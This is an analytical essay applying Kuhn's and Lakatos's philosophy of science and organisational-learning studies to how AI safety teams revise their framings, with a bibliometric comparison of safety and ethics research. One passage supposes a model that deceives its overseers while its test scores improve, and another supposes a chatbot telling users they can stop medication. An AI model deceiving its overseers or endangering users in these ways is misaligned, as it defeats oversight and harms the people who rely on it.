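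Someone also has to work on the alternative. Kuhn believes that the inventors of new paradigms are almost always young or new to the field, though he says this needs systematic study. Later researchers have tested a related idea by examining what happens to fields after leading scientists die. If Kuhn is right, a field can tolerate stubborn individuals as long as newcomers are free to ignore them. He thinks some people, such as the chemist Joseph Priestley, were unreasonable to hold out as long as they did, but he finds no point at which holding out becomes illogical.

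### Lakatos's test: new predictions or only repairs

The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to distinguish productive persistence from stubbornness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes it as a radical revision of Karl Popper's criterion for what counts as science, which was whether observations could prove a theory false. Lakatos evaluated a series of theories, which he called a research programme. In *Methodology of scientific research programmes*, he describes a programme as having a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they may change when a prediction fails.

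Changing the protective belt is a normal part of science. A change is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts something unexpected, and empirically progressive if at least some of those predictions turn out to be true. *Science as Successful Prediction*, an excerpt from Lakatos's 1970 writing, states that a theory is acceptable only if it leads to the discovery of new facts. A programme is degenerating if its members only adjust it to fit unfavourable evidence.

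Uranus, for example, did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory implied. Astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, then looked for the planet and found Neptune. The naturalist Philip Gosse, who believed that God had created the world in 4004 BC, kept his theory too, by proposing that God had put the fossils in the rocks at the creation. Both proposals removed a conflict with the evidence, but only the astronomers' proposal predicted where something new could be found.

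The same test works for a safety framing. Suppose a content team has raised its chatbot's share of acceptable replies to 99%, but users are still coming to harm. The team says that its prompts missed some risky requests, and adds those requests. This response is progressive if the team also predicts which users will now be safer, and the prediction proves correct. If the team only adds more prompts after each new case of harm, it is adjusting to failures after the fact.

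Supporters of the relationship framing have to pass the test too. They might predict that giving a chatbot memory of past conversations will cause heavy users to see their friends less, even if its replies to test prompts don't change. The company could check by giving memory to a randomly chosen half of its users. If heavy users in both halves saw their friends equally often, and supporters answered that the effect must take longer to appear, they would be making a repair of their own and would need to say how much longer.

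Science-Education-Research's *A Model of Science* notes that changes should also make sense within the logic of the programme. OpenAI's break reminders fit the relationship framing better than the idea of a forbidden reply, which gives no reason to think a user needs a break. If a company keeps borrowing remedies from a rival framing, that is some evidence that its own framing is too narrow.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, shows how hard the test is to apply while research is under way. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, recounts the field's history in Kuhn's terms, but one can also read it in Lakatos's. Early researchers studied individual artificial neurons and found that many responded to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons.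 This preserved the core assumption that networks contain meaningful features, and gave researchers a reason to look for them in patterns of activity across many neurons. Using sparse dictionary learning, they found many patterns that each seemed to have a single meaning, which made the change progressive by Lakatos's standard.

Problems then accumulated. Small dictionaries missed some features, while larger ones split features into pieces. Researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature, and some of their repairs were inconsistent. Sharkey judged in 2025 that the approach had entered a crisis and suggested breaking down the model's parameters instead of its activity. He acknowledged that this method did not yet scale well, and reported that work with the older methods was still making real progress. The inconsistent repairs are a sign of degeneration and the continuing discoveries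 are a sign of progress, so Lakatos's test alone could not have settled whether a laboratory should stop, a decision that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had to make.

The test also has no time limit, since a programme that looks degenerate may recover. It is better suited to questions about causes than to questions about values, which no prediction can settle. An experiment could show that memory causes users to lose friends, and a company could accept the result but still deny that lost friendships are a safety problem.

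### The dispute over "preparadigmatic" alignment

Researchers often call alignment preparadigmatic, usually meaning that it has no shared standards for good work. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi contrasts the field with complexity theory, which studies how hard computational problems are. A complexity theorist can usually tell how a paper fits into the field from the type of result, while alignment readers often have to guess from the author's name and a few keywords.

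Shimi argues that alignment should not settle on a paradigm quickly. He divides the subject into what AI systems will be like, what it means for them to behave well, and how to make them do so. The field could unite around a fundamental concept such as agency, roughly what makes something pursue goals. Fully understanding agency might make alignment easy, but comparable progress in other sciences took decades or centuries, and dangerous AI could arrive sooner. Alternatively, the field could agree on assumptions about future systems and good behaviour, and have everyone work on solutions. Researchers would then have a well-defined problem, but it might be the wrong one. Shimi prefers to let several paradigms coexist and to have researchers state their assumptions.

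Some readers replied that they knew of nobody who wanted to settle on a paradigm so soon. Shimi said he had heard this view in private conversations, so it is hard to know how common it was. His argument still applies to an organisation that has never declared a paradigm but funds only projects that share one set of assumptions.

Thomas Kwa, who also works on alignment, thinks many people misread Kuhn. In Kwa's reading, a paradigm wins because it solves problems that rival groups already recognise as acute. Kwa therefore argues that researchers should find out which problems other groups consider important and solve them with their own approach, rather than spend a lot of time explaining that approach in the hope that everyone will converge. In *Paradigm-Building for AGI Safety Research*, Berg (2022) starts instead from the principles of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out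 how to do the most good. He then formalises the safety problem and sets out the questions the field must answer to solve it.

Franklin's success supports Kwa, since the Leyden jar was a striking puzzle for anyone who studied electricity. But Kwa's advice depends on rival groups having some acute problems in common. A researcher who worries about superintelligence may regard chatbot dependence as a side issue, and a clinician may think the same about superintelligence. Winning this way is also risky, because a method that solves an urgent problem in current systems could become the standard approach to a different problem in later ones before anyone has shown that it works there.

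Another proposal is for researchers to seek consensus on the foundations of each research agenda. They would try to agree on whether an agenda would contribute meaningfully to aligning a very capable system if it succeeded, without having to agree on which agenda is the most promising. An interpretability researcher and a sceptic might both accept that detecting deception inside a model would help, while disagreeing about whether anyone can do it. To find such points of agreement, researchers could state their assumptions more clearly and invite others to criticise them.

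The argument for this is that there is no feedback about systems nobody has built yet, and that the first serious failure could be irreversible. The main drawback is lost research time, because the people best able to judge an agenda's foundations are often the ones who would otherwise be doing the research. A few influential critics might also stop work on a good idea.

The central question is how well results from current systems apply to more capable ones. If they apply well, researchers can mostly rely on testing their agendas and dropping the ones that fail. If they don't, examining assumptions is one of the few checks available. The case for relying on experiments should strengthen as the systems researchers can test become more like the ones they fear.

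The label "preparadigmatic" is also disputed. Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability has had a paradigm from the start, because it inherited its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the study of cognition through networks of simple units. For example, researchers look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron, much as Hubel and Wiesel did with biological neurons in 1959. Sharkey concedes that the field could reasonably count as preparadigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning. Kuhn called his own division into periods before and after a paradigm "much too schematic", since each early school has something much like a paradigm of its own. Alignment could therefore lack a shared paradigm even if every company's safety team has its own.

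Whether alignment has a paradigm affects how much patience a framing deserves. Newton's followers could justify 60 years of patience by pointing to everything else his theory had explained. A school in a divided field has no comparable record, so it has a weaker case for ignoring its rivals. But its rivals have no such record either, so the school's members may reasonably reject a new framing that has achieved as little as their own.

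### Deadlines, companies and failures that nobody has observed

Kuhn drew his evidence from the physical sciences and warned that other occupations differ. He observed that engineers and many doctors have to take on problems because they are urgent, while scientists can choose problems they have the tools to solve. AI safety is closer to engineering in this respect. It aims to make particular systems safe, and discovering how they work is useful mainly for doing that.

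Scientific change can be slow. Copernicus won few converts for almost a century after his death, although most chemists took no more than a decade to see that Lavoisier's theory fitted the facts better than Priestley's. Even a decade is a long time for an AI company, which may release several models in a year. A deadline can speed up change, and Kuhn notes that pressure to reform the calendar made errors in astronomy harder to ignore. But he warns that too much concern with useful problems can hold a science back, because researchers may attempt problems beyond their methods.

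A safety team can ease this conflict by treating the explanation of an anomaly and the decision to release a model as separate questions. Its researchers can keep trying to explain the anomaly within the existing framing while the company delays the model or restricts its use. Kuhn's case for patience supports continuing the research, but it doesn't support releasing the model, because astronomers who left the moon's motion unexplained weren't exposing anyone to a new product.

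Companies also lack the insulation that Kuhn considers important. Scientists write mainly for colleagues who share their standards. They convert to a new paradigm a few at a time, so supporters of the old and new approaches work side by side for years. In a company, managers can reassign a whole team in a day. A company can therefore adopt a good framing much faster than a scientific field would, but its managers can also close the only group working on an alternative. Outside researchers may be able to continue that work if the company gives them access.

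Kuhn's account fits worst where nobody can observe the failure, because a crisis begins only when people notice anomalies. If a model learned to deceive its overseers successfully, its test scores could keep improving and the team would have no reason to doubt its framing. The first clear anomaly might be a disaster. Warning signs in weaker models help only if people agree on what they mean, and Kuhn's history suggests that they often won't. Priestley, for example, thought he had solved a puzzle within phlogiston theory, while Lavoisier saw the same result as evidence against the whole theory.

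A team can reduce this ambiguity by writing down its predictions before it sees the results. If it believes that good replies to single prompts make a chatbot safe, it can state how often a model that passes those prompts should fail in month-long simulated conversations, and what failure rate would change its mind. Its critics can do the same. The two sides may still disagree about what the result implies for a much more capable model, but neither could later claim to have expected whatever happened.

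## Experiments and long-run records: does success cause persistence?

Theories of organisational learning imply that success makes organisations slower to change. This is hard to test, because an organisation whose approach still works is usually right to keep it. Researchers need a case in which conditions change for many organisations on the same known date and the old approach stops working. They can then check whether the organisations that had done best before that date changed least after it, and whether changing so little hurt their performance.

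### Airlines and trucking firms after deregulation

In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) found two such cases in American transport. Until October 1978, a federal board decided which airlines could enter the industry and controlled their prices, so airlines competed mainly by adding flights on existing routes and improving service. After deregulation, they could do better by connecting flights through hub airports, selling cheap tickets with limited service, or concentrating on customers who would pay more. A 1980 law removed similar controls on trucking, and price competition then forced firms to cut costs.

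Audia and colleagues followed 25 airlines and 125 trucking firms from five years before deregulation to five years after. They measured success by return on sales (profit as a share of revenue) and compared each company with the median of its industry. To measure persistence, they chose seven ratios in each industry that they expected deregulation to change, such as an airline's marketing expenses per mile or a trucking firm's average load. They counted a company as persistent if its ratios varied little over the five years after deregulation.

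In both industries, more successful companies persisted more. Audia and colleagues report this effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely companies typically differ. An airline that had been one standard deviation more successful than another was on average 0.83 standard deviations more persistent, after the researchers allowed for size, mix of business and changes of chief executive. For trucking firms, the figure was 0.24. Adding past success to the model raised the share of variation it explained among trucking firms only from 9% to 14%, so most of the differences among them had other causes. Among airlines the share rose from 40% to 82%, but a model fitted to 25 companies can easily overstate how much it explains. The researchers cite five earlier studies, of industries ranging from hospitals to semiconductors, that found an effect in the same direction.

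Persistence was also associated with worse performance. For each extra standard deviation of persistence, performance fell by 0.82 standard deviations among airlines and 0.13 among trucking firms, though the trucking result was not statistically significant.

This second finding is weaker than it looks. A company that does unusually well for five years has probably been lucky as well as good, and its results will tend to fall back towards the average whatever it does next. Because the successful companies were also the persistent ones, persistence would be correlated with decline even if it did no harm. The models of decline don't control for past performance. Among trucking firms, the simple correlation between persistence and change in performance was −0.12. Holding past performance constant, using the correlations that Audia and colleagues published, changes it to about −0.01. Among airlines,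 the same calculation changes it from −0.39 to −0.21, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in a sample of 25. The calculation leaves out company size and the other controls, so it doesn't refute the airline result, but the records are much better evidence that success leads to persistence than that persistence then hurts performance.

The measure of persistence is also flawed. It covers only the years after deregulation, so an airline that rebuilt its whole strategy in the first month and then kept to it would score as highly persistent. An airline that changed course every year without any plan would score as adaptable.

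For AI safety, the closest equivalent of deregulation might be a sudden change in how people use a product, such as users starting to talk to a chatbot every night instead of asking it occasional questions. The airlines' results suggest that a team with a good record on single replies would be slower than others to revise its tests. But every airline measured itself by profit both before and after 1978, so the airlines had to change their methods without having to decide that profit had been the wrong measure.

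### A simulated phone company

Company records can't show what managers were thinking, so Audia and colleagues also ran an experiment. Each of 168 final-year students at an American university managed a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds, each representing a year. The company began with 7% of its regional market, and the researchers told the students to aim for 25%.

For the first eight rounds, the government limited competition and the market grew by 20–30% a year. Students gained market share by entering new areas, buying radio capacity and rapidly increasing their advertising and sales staff. Then the government opened the regions to outside competitors, and growth slowed to 12–14%. Extra advertising and staff now brought in few customers and greatly reduced profits. The best strategies were to form alliances with other companies and to cut prices, which had not worked before.

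The researchers randomly chose some students to receive more detailed advice at the start about what would work, which made those students more successful than the others. They then measured how much each student kept increasing advertising and sales staff after round 8. A rise of one standard deviation in past success led to 0.40 standard deviations more persistence. Persistence reduced profits, and including it in the model raised the share of variation explained in how far profits fell from 2% to 56%. We can be certain that the old strategy had become the worse one, because the researchers wrote the formulas that determined profits.

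The students knew that conditions had changed. They received several warnings and an official notice one round before deregulation. At the end, they were asked whether the regulator had made decisions affecting the whole industry, and their average answer was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who were more aware of the change did not persist less. A safety team could therefore know that people are using its product differently and still respond by doing more of what it already does.

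To find out why success had this effect, the researchers asked students after round 9 how they felt about their results and what they expected next. They also recorded what information students requested in the last five rounds. Some of it came from industry executives who had supported the character the student was playing, and some from executives who had questioned that character's judgement. The table shows how strongly each factor correlated with past success and with later persistence.

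| Factor | Correlation with past success | Correlation with later persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with results | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Confidence in advertising and sales staff | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Self-efficacy (belief that one can reach a given market share) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Goals for market share | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| All information requested | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information from supporters | −0.09 | 0.05 |
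| Information from critics | −0.18 | −0.11 |

When the researchers put all these factors into one model, the remaining effect of past success fell from 0.40 to 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. They concluded that past success had its effect mainly by changing students' beliefs and goals.

Satisfied students set themselves higher goals and were more confident of reaching them, and those with the highest goals persisted most. This kind of persistence is often explained by complacency, meaning that successful managers stop trying, but that explanation does not fit these students. Ambition normally helps people, but if they are wrong about what works, it makes them do more of the wrong thing. A safety team in this position would look energetic from outside, since it would be writing more prompts, training more filters and setting stricter targets for its test scores.

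Successful students also requested about as much information as everyone else, but asked their critics for less of it. This would be a useful finding for organisations, which can easily check whom their managers consult, but the evidence is weak. Students made an average of 1.3 requests to critics in five rounds, and the correlation between these requests and persistence (−0.11) is small enough to be due to chance in a group this size. The effect looks strong only in models that also include requests to supporters, and students who consulted one group tended to consult the other. Audia and colleagues report that a separate analysis, testing one factor at a time, still supported the effect.

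A larger problem is that the successful students had received more advice as well as better results. They may have kept advertising because an apparently expert source had told them in detail that it worked. The researchers could have separated the effects of advice and success by giving everybody the same advice and varying only their results. The students also answered the questionnaire only once, so it can't establish that high goals caused the persistence. And the participants were students who decided alone, with no colleagues to argue with and no careers at stake.

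Even so, the experiment comes closer than most real cases to meeting the test for resistance set out at the start. The students had access to evidence against the old strategy, and confidence seems to explain their behaviour better than the strategy's merits do. In round 9, a student with eight good years behind them could reasonably have given the strategy another chance. By round 12, they had seen the effect on profits several times, and keeping the strategy was much harder to justify.

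The students saw their profits after every round, and many still persisted. A safety team gets no such signal, so it would probably persist for longer. Nobody tested this in the simulation, though, and a real team has outside critics it can hear for free.

Audia and colleagues suggest that a successful organisation should adopt an additional goal on which it is doing badly. Boeing, for example, had the largest share of the aircraft market, and its executives began to look at how many of the planes that airlines flew were new. Old planes, including Boeing's own, then counted as competitors. Airlines were keeping them mainly because new ones were expensive, so the new measure gave Boeing a reason to cut its costs drastically. A chatbot company with 99% acceptable replies could similarly report how many of its heavy users still see their friends, as well as how many replies are acceptable. However,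 the Boeing case is an anecdote, and neither of the two studies tested the advice.

### Computer makers that changed too readily

Barnett and Pontikes (2008), in *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia*, argue instead that success can make companies too willing to change. The Red Queen is the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Competing companies are in a similar position, because each improvement by one forces its rivals to improve. Those that survive become very good at competing in their own market, which makes them less suited to others. But their managers take survival as a sign that the company is good at competing in general. Barnett (2017), in *Why You Don’t Understand Disruption*, calls this mistake success bias.

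Barnett and Pontikes tested the argument on the history of 2,602 companies that made general-purpose computers in the United States up to 1994. They divided the industry into mainframes, midrange machines (minicomputers) and microcomputers, which include personal computers. Microcomputers appeared last, so the researchers could study which midrange companies entered that market and how they fared there. At some point, 258 companies sold both midrange machines and microcomputers.

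The study measures a company's experience of competition by adding up the number of rivals it faced in each past year. A company that faced 100 rivals a year for four years has 400 competitor-years of experience. To separate recent from distant experience, the researchers multiply each year's count by 1/√δ, where δ is the number of years that have passed. The company in this example has about 278 competitor-years of recent experience and 122 of distant experience.

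They then model the rate at which companies leave the microcomputer market as a baseline multiplied by e^(dT), where T is the company's total experience in the midrange market, in thousands of competitor-years. The baseline accounts for size, economic conditions and current competition. If d is zero, midrange experience makes no difference. If d were 0.5 (an invented value), a company with 1,000 competitor-years of midrange experience would fail in microcomputers at about 1.65 times the rate of a company with none. A second model of the same form predicts how soon midrange companies enter the microcomputer market. If competition adapts companies to their old market, midrange experience should raise their rate of failure in microcomputers. If competition also makes their managers overconfident, midrange experience should raise their rate of entry, and the researchers expected recent experience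 to affect entry more than distant experience.

The industry's history confirmed both predictions. According to Barnett, the most successful minicomputer companies moved into personal computers very quickly and then failed there at a very high rate. Data General was selling a microcomputer in 1981, as early as IBM, and DEC followed a year later. He tells a similar story about Kodak. It was the first company to move into digital cameras and led that market for a time, although many people remember it as having ignored digital photography. In 1996 a team at its Brazilian headquarters designed a way for people to share photographs over the internet. Barnett thinks Kodak failed because its organisation did not suit a digital business, and that it was if anything too willing to innovate.

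The evidence for a bias in managers' thinking is indirect, as Barnett and Pontikes acknowledge. They observed when companies entered a market and inferred overconfidence from the pattern. A company that has survived many rivals may also have more money or better engineers, and they controlled for size only by sorting companies into small, medium and large. They measured success by survival, while Audia and colleagues used profit. They also counted a company as having left the market if a much larger one bought it, though its owners may have considered the sale a success.

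A high failure rate among the companies that moved also doesn't prove that they should have stayed. The personal computer was destroying the market for minicomputers, so a company that stayed out of the new market might have lasted no longer. Managers can be overconfident about a move even when it is their best option.

### How success can produce both results

The two lines of research conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the researchers measured different things. Audia and colleagues looked at how companies operated, using ratios such as expenses per mile, while Barnett and Pontikes looked at which markets companies entered. A company can enter a new market and operate there exactly as it did before. Barnett says the minicomputer companies did this, since everything about them except the new product remained tuned to their traditional market.

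The students' answers suggest how one cause could lead to both results. Success raised their confidence in a particular strategy, which would lead them to keep using it, and in their own ability, which would lead them to take on new challenges. The simulation gave them little opportunity to enter an unfamiliar business, so they could act on their self-confidence only by advertising more.

If this explanation is right, successful organisations should be quick to add new tasks but slow to change their working methods. They should also do worst in the new tasks that differ most from the old ones. The airline and trucking study did not measure new tasks, and the computer study did not measure working methods. Testing the explanation would require recording both in the same companies, for instance by checking whether minicomputer makers that entered the PC market also changed how they designed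 and sold their machines, and whether those that changed survived longer.

Two other explanations are possible. Successful managers may enjoy changes they start themselves and resist those that others force on them. Deregulation affected every airline, whether or not it wanted to change, while the minicomputer companies chose to enter a new market. Success may also have different effects in different industries. Computer makers depended on launching new products, while airlines had spent 40 years under a regulator that decided who could enter the industry.

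The first explanation makes the clearest prediction about AI companies, which is that a successful safety team will readily accept a new harm as part of its work but apply its existing definitions, tests and remedies. OpenAI's handling of emotional reliance in 2025 fits this prediction, since the company added the harm to its standard tests but reported it as "disallowed content". One case can't show that past success was the reason, because a company with a poor record might also have reused its tests to save time. But it does mean that a long list of harms is poor evidence that a team is open to new framings. Changes the team made when it added the latest harm, such as hiring different people or giving the product team new targets, are better evidence.

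### Whether organisations learn from failure

If success keeps organisations from changing, failure might change them. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, asked whether organisations that improve with experience are learning from their successes or from their failures. They studied rocket launches, where success and failure are easy to tell apart. They found that the more failed launches an organisation had behind it, the more likely it was to succeed. They detected little learning from success, although they did not rule it out in other settings, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

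The space shuttle is an example. During a launch of the shuttle Atlantis in 2002, a piece of foam insulation came off, but NASA counted the mission as a success and investigated very little. Much the same fault occurred a few months later during the launch of Columbia. This time the foam did fatal damage, and all seven crew members died. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, investigators then conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

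An AI company faces the same choice each time a model does something dangerous and nobody is hurt. If a chatbot tells a thousand people that they can stop taking their medication, and all of them ask a doctor first, the company can record the conversations as harmless or as failures that doctors happened to catch.

The statistical evidence that organisations learn from failure is less secure than the shuttle story makes it seem. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that a common model in this field, a version of which Madsen and Desai used, can indicate learning where none exists. Researchers usually predict whether an attempt will fail from the organisation's running totals of past successes and past failures. If the chance of failure falls as past failures accumulate, they conclude that the organisation learns from failure.

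Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 attempts, each with a fixed 1% chance of failure, and learns nothing from them. If we group the attempts by how many failures came before them, each group except the last is a run of successes ending in a single failure, which raises the count and starts the next group. The failure in each group therefore comes when the number of past successes is at its highest for that group. If researchers fit a model that compares attempts with the same number of past failures, they will find that successes appear to make failure more likely. Because the overall failure rate isn't rising, the estimated effect of past failures must offset this, so past failures appear to make failure less likely. The organisation seems to grow careless after successes and to learn from failures, even though every outcome was random.

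Standard significance tests do not detect the error. They assume that each past event's effect on the predictors fades with time, but a running total includes every event permanently. In simulations without any learning, the model produced significant results far more often than the 5% these tests should allow.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* then applies the model to 41,704 liver transplants at 99 American centres, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day. In the real records, each past death at a centre appeared to reduce the next patient's risk by 0.17 percentage points. When a computer assigned the deaths at random, this apparent learning effect was about twice as large, at 0.35 points.

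A simpler test, which avoids the problem, is whether a death affects the next few operations at the same centre. Records of more than 111,000 transplants showed no sign of learning. The normal risk of dying within a day was about 1%, and after a death the next patient's risk was 0.74 percentage points higher. The estimate is imprecise, and the increase might come from something that affected both operations, such as a tired team or a run of difficult cases. Transplants at a centre were on average about nine days apart, so the test would also miss slow learning, such as a centre taking a year to revise its procedures.

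Madsen and Desai may still be right, since their model differed in some respects from the simplified one. The flaw also does not always determine the result. A study of heart surgeons used the same kind of model and found that individual surgeons did worse after their own failures. But the running totals can no longer show whether organisations learn more from failure than from success.

Fieldwork gives some reasons why they might learn little from either. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many failures in their organisations deserved blame and how many were treated as blameworthy. They usually said perhaps 2–5% deserved it, but 70–90% were treated that way. People who expect blame do not report what went wrong. Managers may also persist because of a failure. Audia and colleagues contrast their results with research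 on escalation of commitment, in which people who chose a losing course stay with it, partly to avoid admitting they were wrong.

An AI safety team is less able to learn from failure than a launch company or a transplant centre. Everyone agrees that a launch has failed if the rocket explodes, and that a transplant has failed if the patient dies. But a chatbot user's gradual loss of friends counts as a failure only under the relationship framing, so a team with a different framing never records the failures that might change its mind.

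### Who enters a field after its leader dies

A field can also change when different people take it over. Kuhn expected new paradigms to come mainly from newcomers, which is possible only if they are free to ignore the field's leaders. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines whether they are, by studying what happened to areas of the life sciences after an eminent researcher died early. An early death makes a better test than a retirement, because a scientist might retire when a field has run out of ideas, but the state of a field is unlikely to determine when somebody dies.

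After the death, the scientist's former collaborators published fewer articles in the field, and people who had never worked with the scientist published more. An earlier version of the paper, which covered the fields of 452 scientists, reported an average increase of 8.6% in articles by these outsiders. The increase is modest, but Azoulay and colleagues found that the additional articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Their authors were often new to the field and drew on a different body of earlier research than the field had been using.

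Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive. This can happen without the leader blocking anyone. Outsiders may expect a hostile review, or they may assume that the leading group will win the available grants and solve the best problems first. The second reason is a sensible choice about where to work and involves no resistance to new ideas. The success of the new articles suggests that the field had been missing something, though citations measure influence and can't show that the newcomers were right.

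A leader's death did not always open a field to outsiders. Azoulay and colleagues found that intellectual, social and financial barriers all kept outsiders away, and that newcomers entered only fields that were less hostile to outside ideas. If a close group of collaborators still reviewed the papers and distributed the money, the field could stay closed without its leader. Similarly, an AI company that replaced its head of safety but kept the same reviewers, interview questions and launch tests might change little.

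The result gives some support to March's simulation, in which newcomers helped an organisation because a few of them were right about things it had got wrong. It also qualifies Kuhn's optimism, because newcomers who could have ignored the leader often stayed out of the field. But the study covers only eminent scientists, so it can't separate the effect of their success from that of their age or their control of resources. It also measures only who publishes in a field, so it can't show whether anyone already there changed their mind.

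Academic biology also differs from AI safety in how its leaders leave. When a scientist dies, their influence over hiring, reviews and grants ends. Most prominent people in AI safety are in mid-career, and those who leave one company often join or found another, where they may teach the old framing.

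## A technical problem or a social one: publication records and the arguments behind them

Publication records can also show how two neighbouring fields treat each other. AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study how AI causes harm, but they frame the problem differently. Safety researchers tend to look for causes inside the model, such as a badly chosen objective, and want people to be able to control it. Ethics researchers study discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody answers for. They also look for causes in the institutions that build and use AI, so they often describe a problem as social when safety researchers treat it as technical.

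Since late 2025, several groups of researchers have counted papers to measure how separate the two communities are. They found a clear separation, but its size depends heavily on how they labelled the papers. Separation does not by itself show resistance, because people who specialise will drift apart even if they have no quarrel.

### How often the two communities work together

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, maps who has written papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and labelled them as follows.

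1. They compiled 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "human rights". About 11,800 papers contained at least one.
2. Many of these papers were irrelevant, so a language model read the titles and abstracts and kept only papers whose main contribution was to safety or ethics. That left 6,442.
3. For each paper, they divided the number of safety keywords by the number of keywords of both kinds. A score of 1 meant pure safety (2,874 papers), 0 meant pure ethics (2,959), and anything in between meant mixed (609).
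4. They scored authors in the same way across all their papers, and built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two.

Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller measured it as the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same community, safety or ethics, and found that it was 83.1%. To test whether chance could explain this, they used null models, which are randomised versions of the same network. One model kept every link but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. Another kept each author's number of collaborators but chose the collaborators at random. They ran each model 1,000 times, and the real figure exceeded over 99% of the random ones. Judging by their percentages, about 51% of links would stay inside one community if authors chose collaborators without regard to community.

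However, labelling authors by their papers produces some homophily on its own. Suppose every author writes two papers with different people, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Authors join the community that matches their papers, or toss again if they have one of each. If two people have written a safety paper together, each has a 75% chance of ending up in the safety community, so they end up in the same community 62.5% of the time, even though nobody chose a collaborator by community. Shuffling the labels does not reveal this effect, because it separates each author's label from the papers that produced it. The real network is much more complicated, so the example can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from labelling.

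Mixed authors make up 51% of the network, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of two closed camps. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as links between people who work exclusively on one side, but they seem to have assigned each mixed author to the community that author leaned towards, because the published percentages fit a calculation in which everyone belongs to one of two groups. Drawing the line between the groups elsewhere would have changed the figure.

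Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who connect the two communities. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, the shortest path from Ana to Chloe has two steps. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. (The abstract of *Mind the Gap!* attributes more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are for authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that the exchange between the fields depends on a handful of people. But the figure is 86.4% even when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so the reliance on a few prolific authors is mostly a feature of the whole network and has little to do with the divide between the fields.

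Their evidence on distance is also mixed. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were random. But the figure is 23.6% for pairs within safety and only 15.0% for pairs within ethics, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

Specialisation could explain much of the remaining separation. Heart surgeons presumably write few papers with dermatologists, but that isn't evidence that either group is resisting the other. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two fields share many themes. To support this claim, they would need to compare safety and ethics with other pairs of specialties that overlap as much. Co-authorship records also can't show whether researchers read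 and use each other's work without writing together.

### What counts as a safety paper

The keyword lists partly determine the result. Roytburg and Miller put "AI governance" and "AI regulation" on the ethics list, so a safety researcher who writes a paper about regulation shifts towards ethics in their data, which makes the safety community look more technical.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, defined safety research differently. It used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. A paper counted as safety research if its main aim was to align, interpret or secure highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Silva chose this narrow definition because AI companies use it in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which risks oblige them to act. Work on the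 reliability of ordinary models was classified separately. The count was 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

Silva then matched 4,317 papers that appeared in both studies. The table shows how papers with each of Roytburg and Miller's labels are classified under Silva's definitions. It lists explainability papers separately, although Roytburg and Miller counted them as safety.

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | Other machine learning |
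|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies largely agree on what ethics research is, but only about a quarter of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's safety group count as safety by Silva's definition. Their results can't be combined to show that a closed safety community ignores harm to people, because they describe different sets of papers.

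Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, counted a still wider range of work as AI safety. They searched for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and kept only those that stated making AI safe as a motivation. Of the eight types of risk they identified, noise and outliers in data drew the most papers. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

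The review concludes that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering safety and is much broader than the prevention of human extinction. The search favoured this result to some extent, because "robust" is a common word in papers about noisy data and the review left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The work it found is also mostly technical. New algorithms were the largest category of proposed solutions, and the search terms did not include "bias" or "fairness". The review is good evidence against equating safety research with work on existential risk, but it gives little reason to think that safety researchers study society.

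### Whose harm the papers mention

Silva mainly asked whom each field describes as harmed. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Safety abstracts usually describe a problem as something the model does, using words such as "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak". Ethics abstracts more often name the people affected, or use words such as "bias" and "fairness". The two framings of the chatbot case differ in a similar way, with one team counting bad replies and another asking what happens to users.

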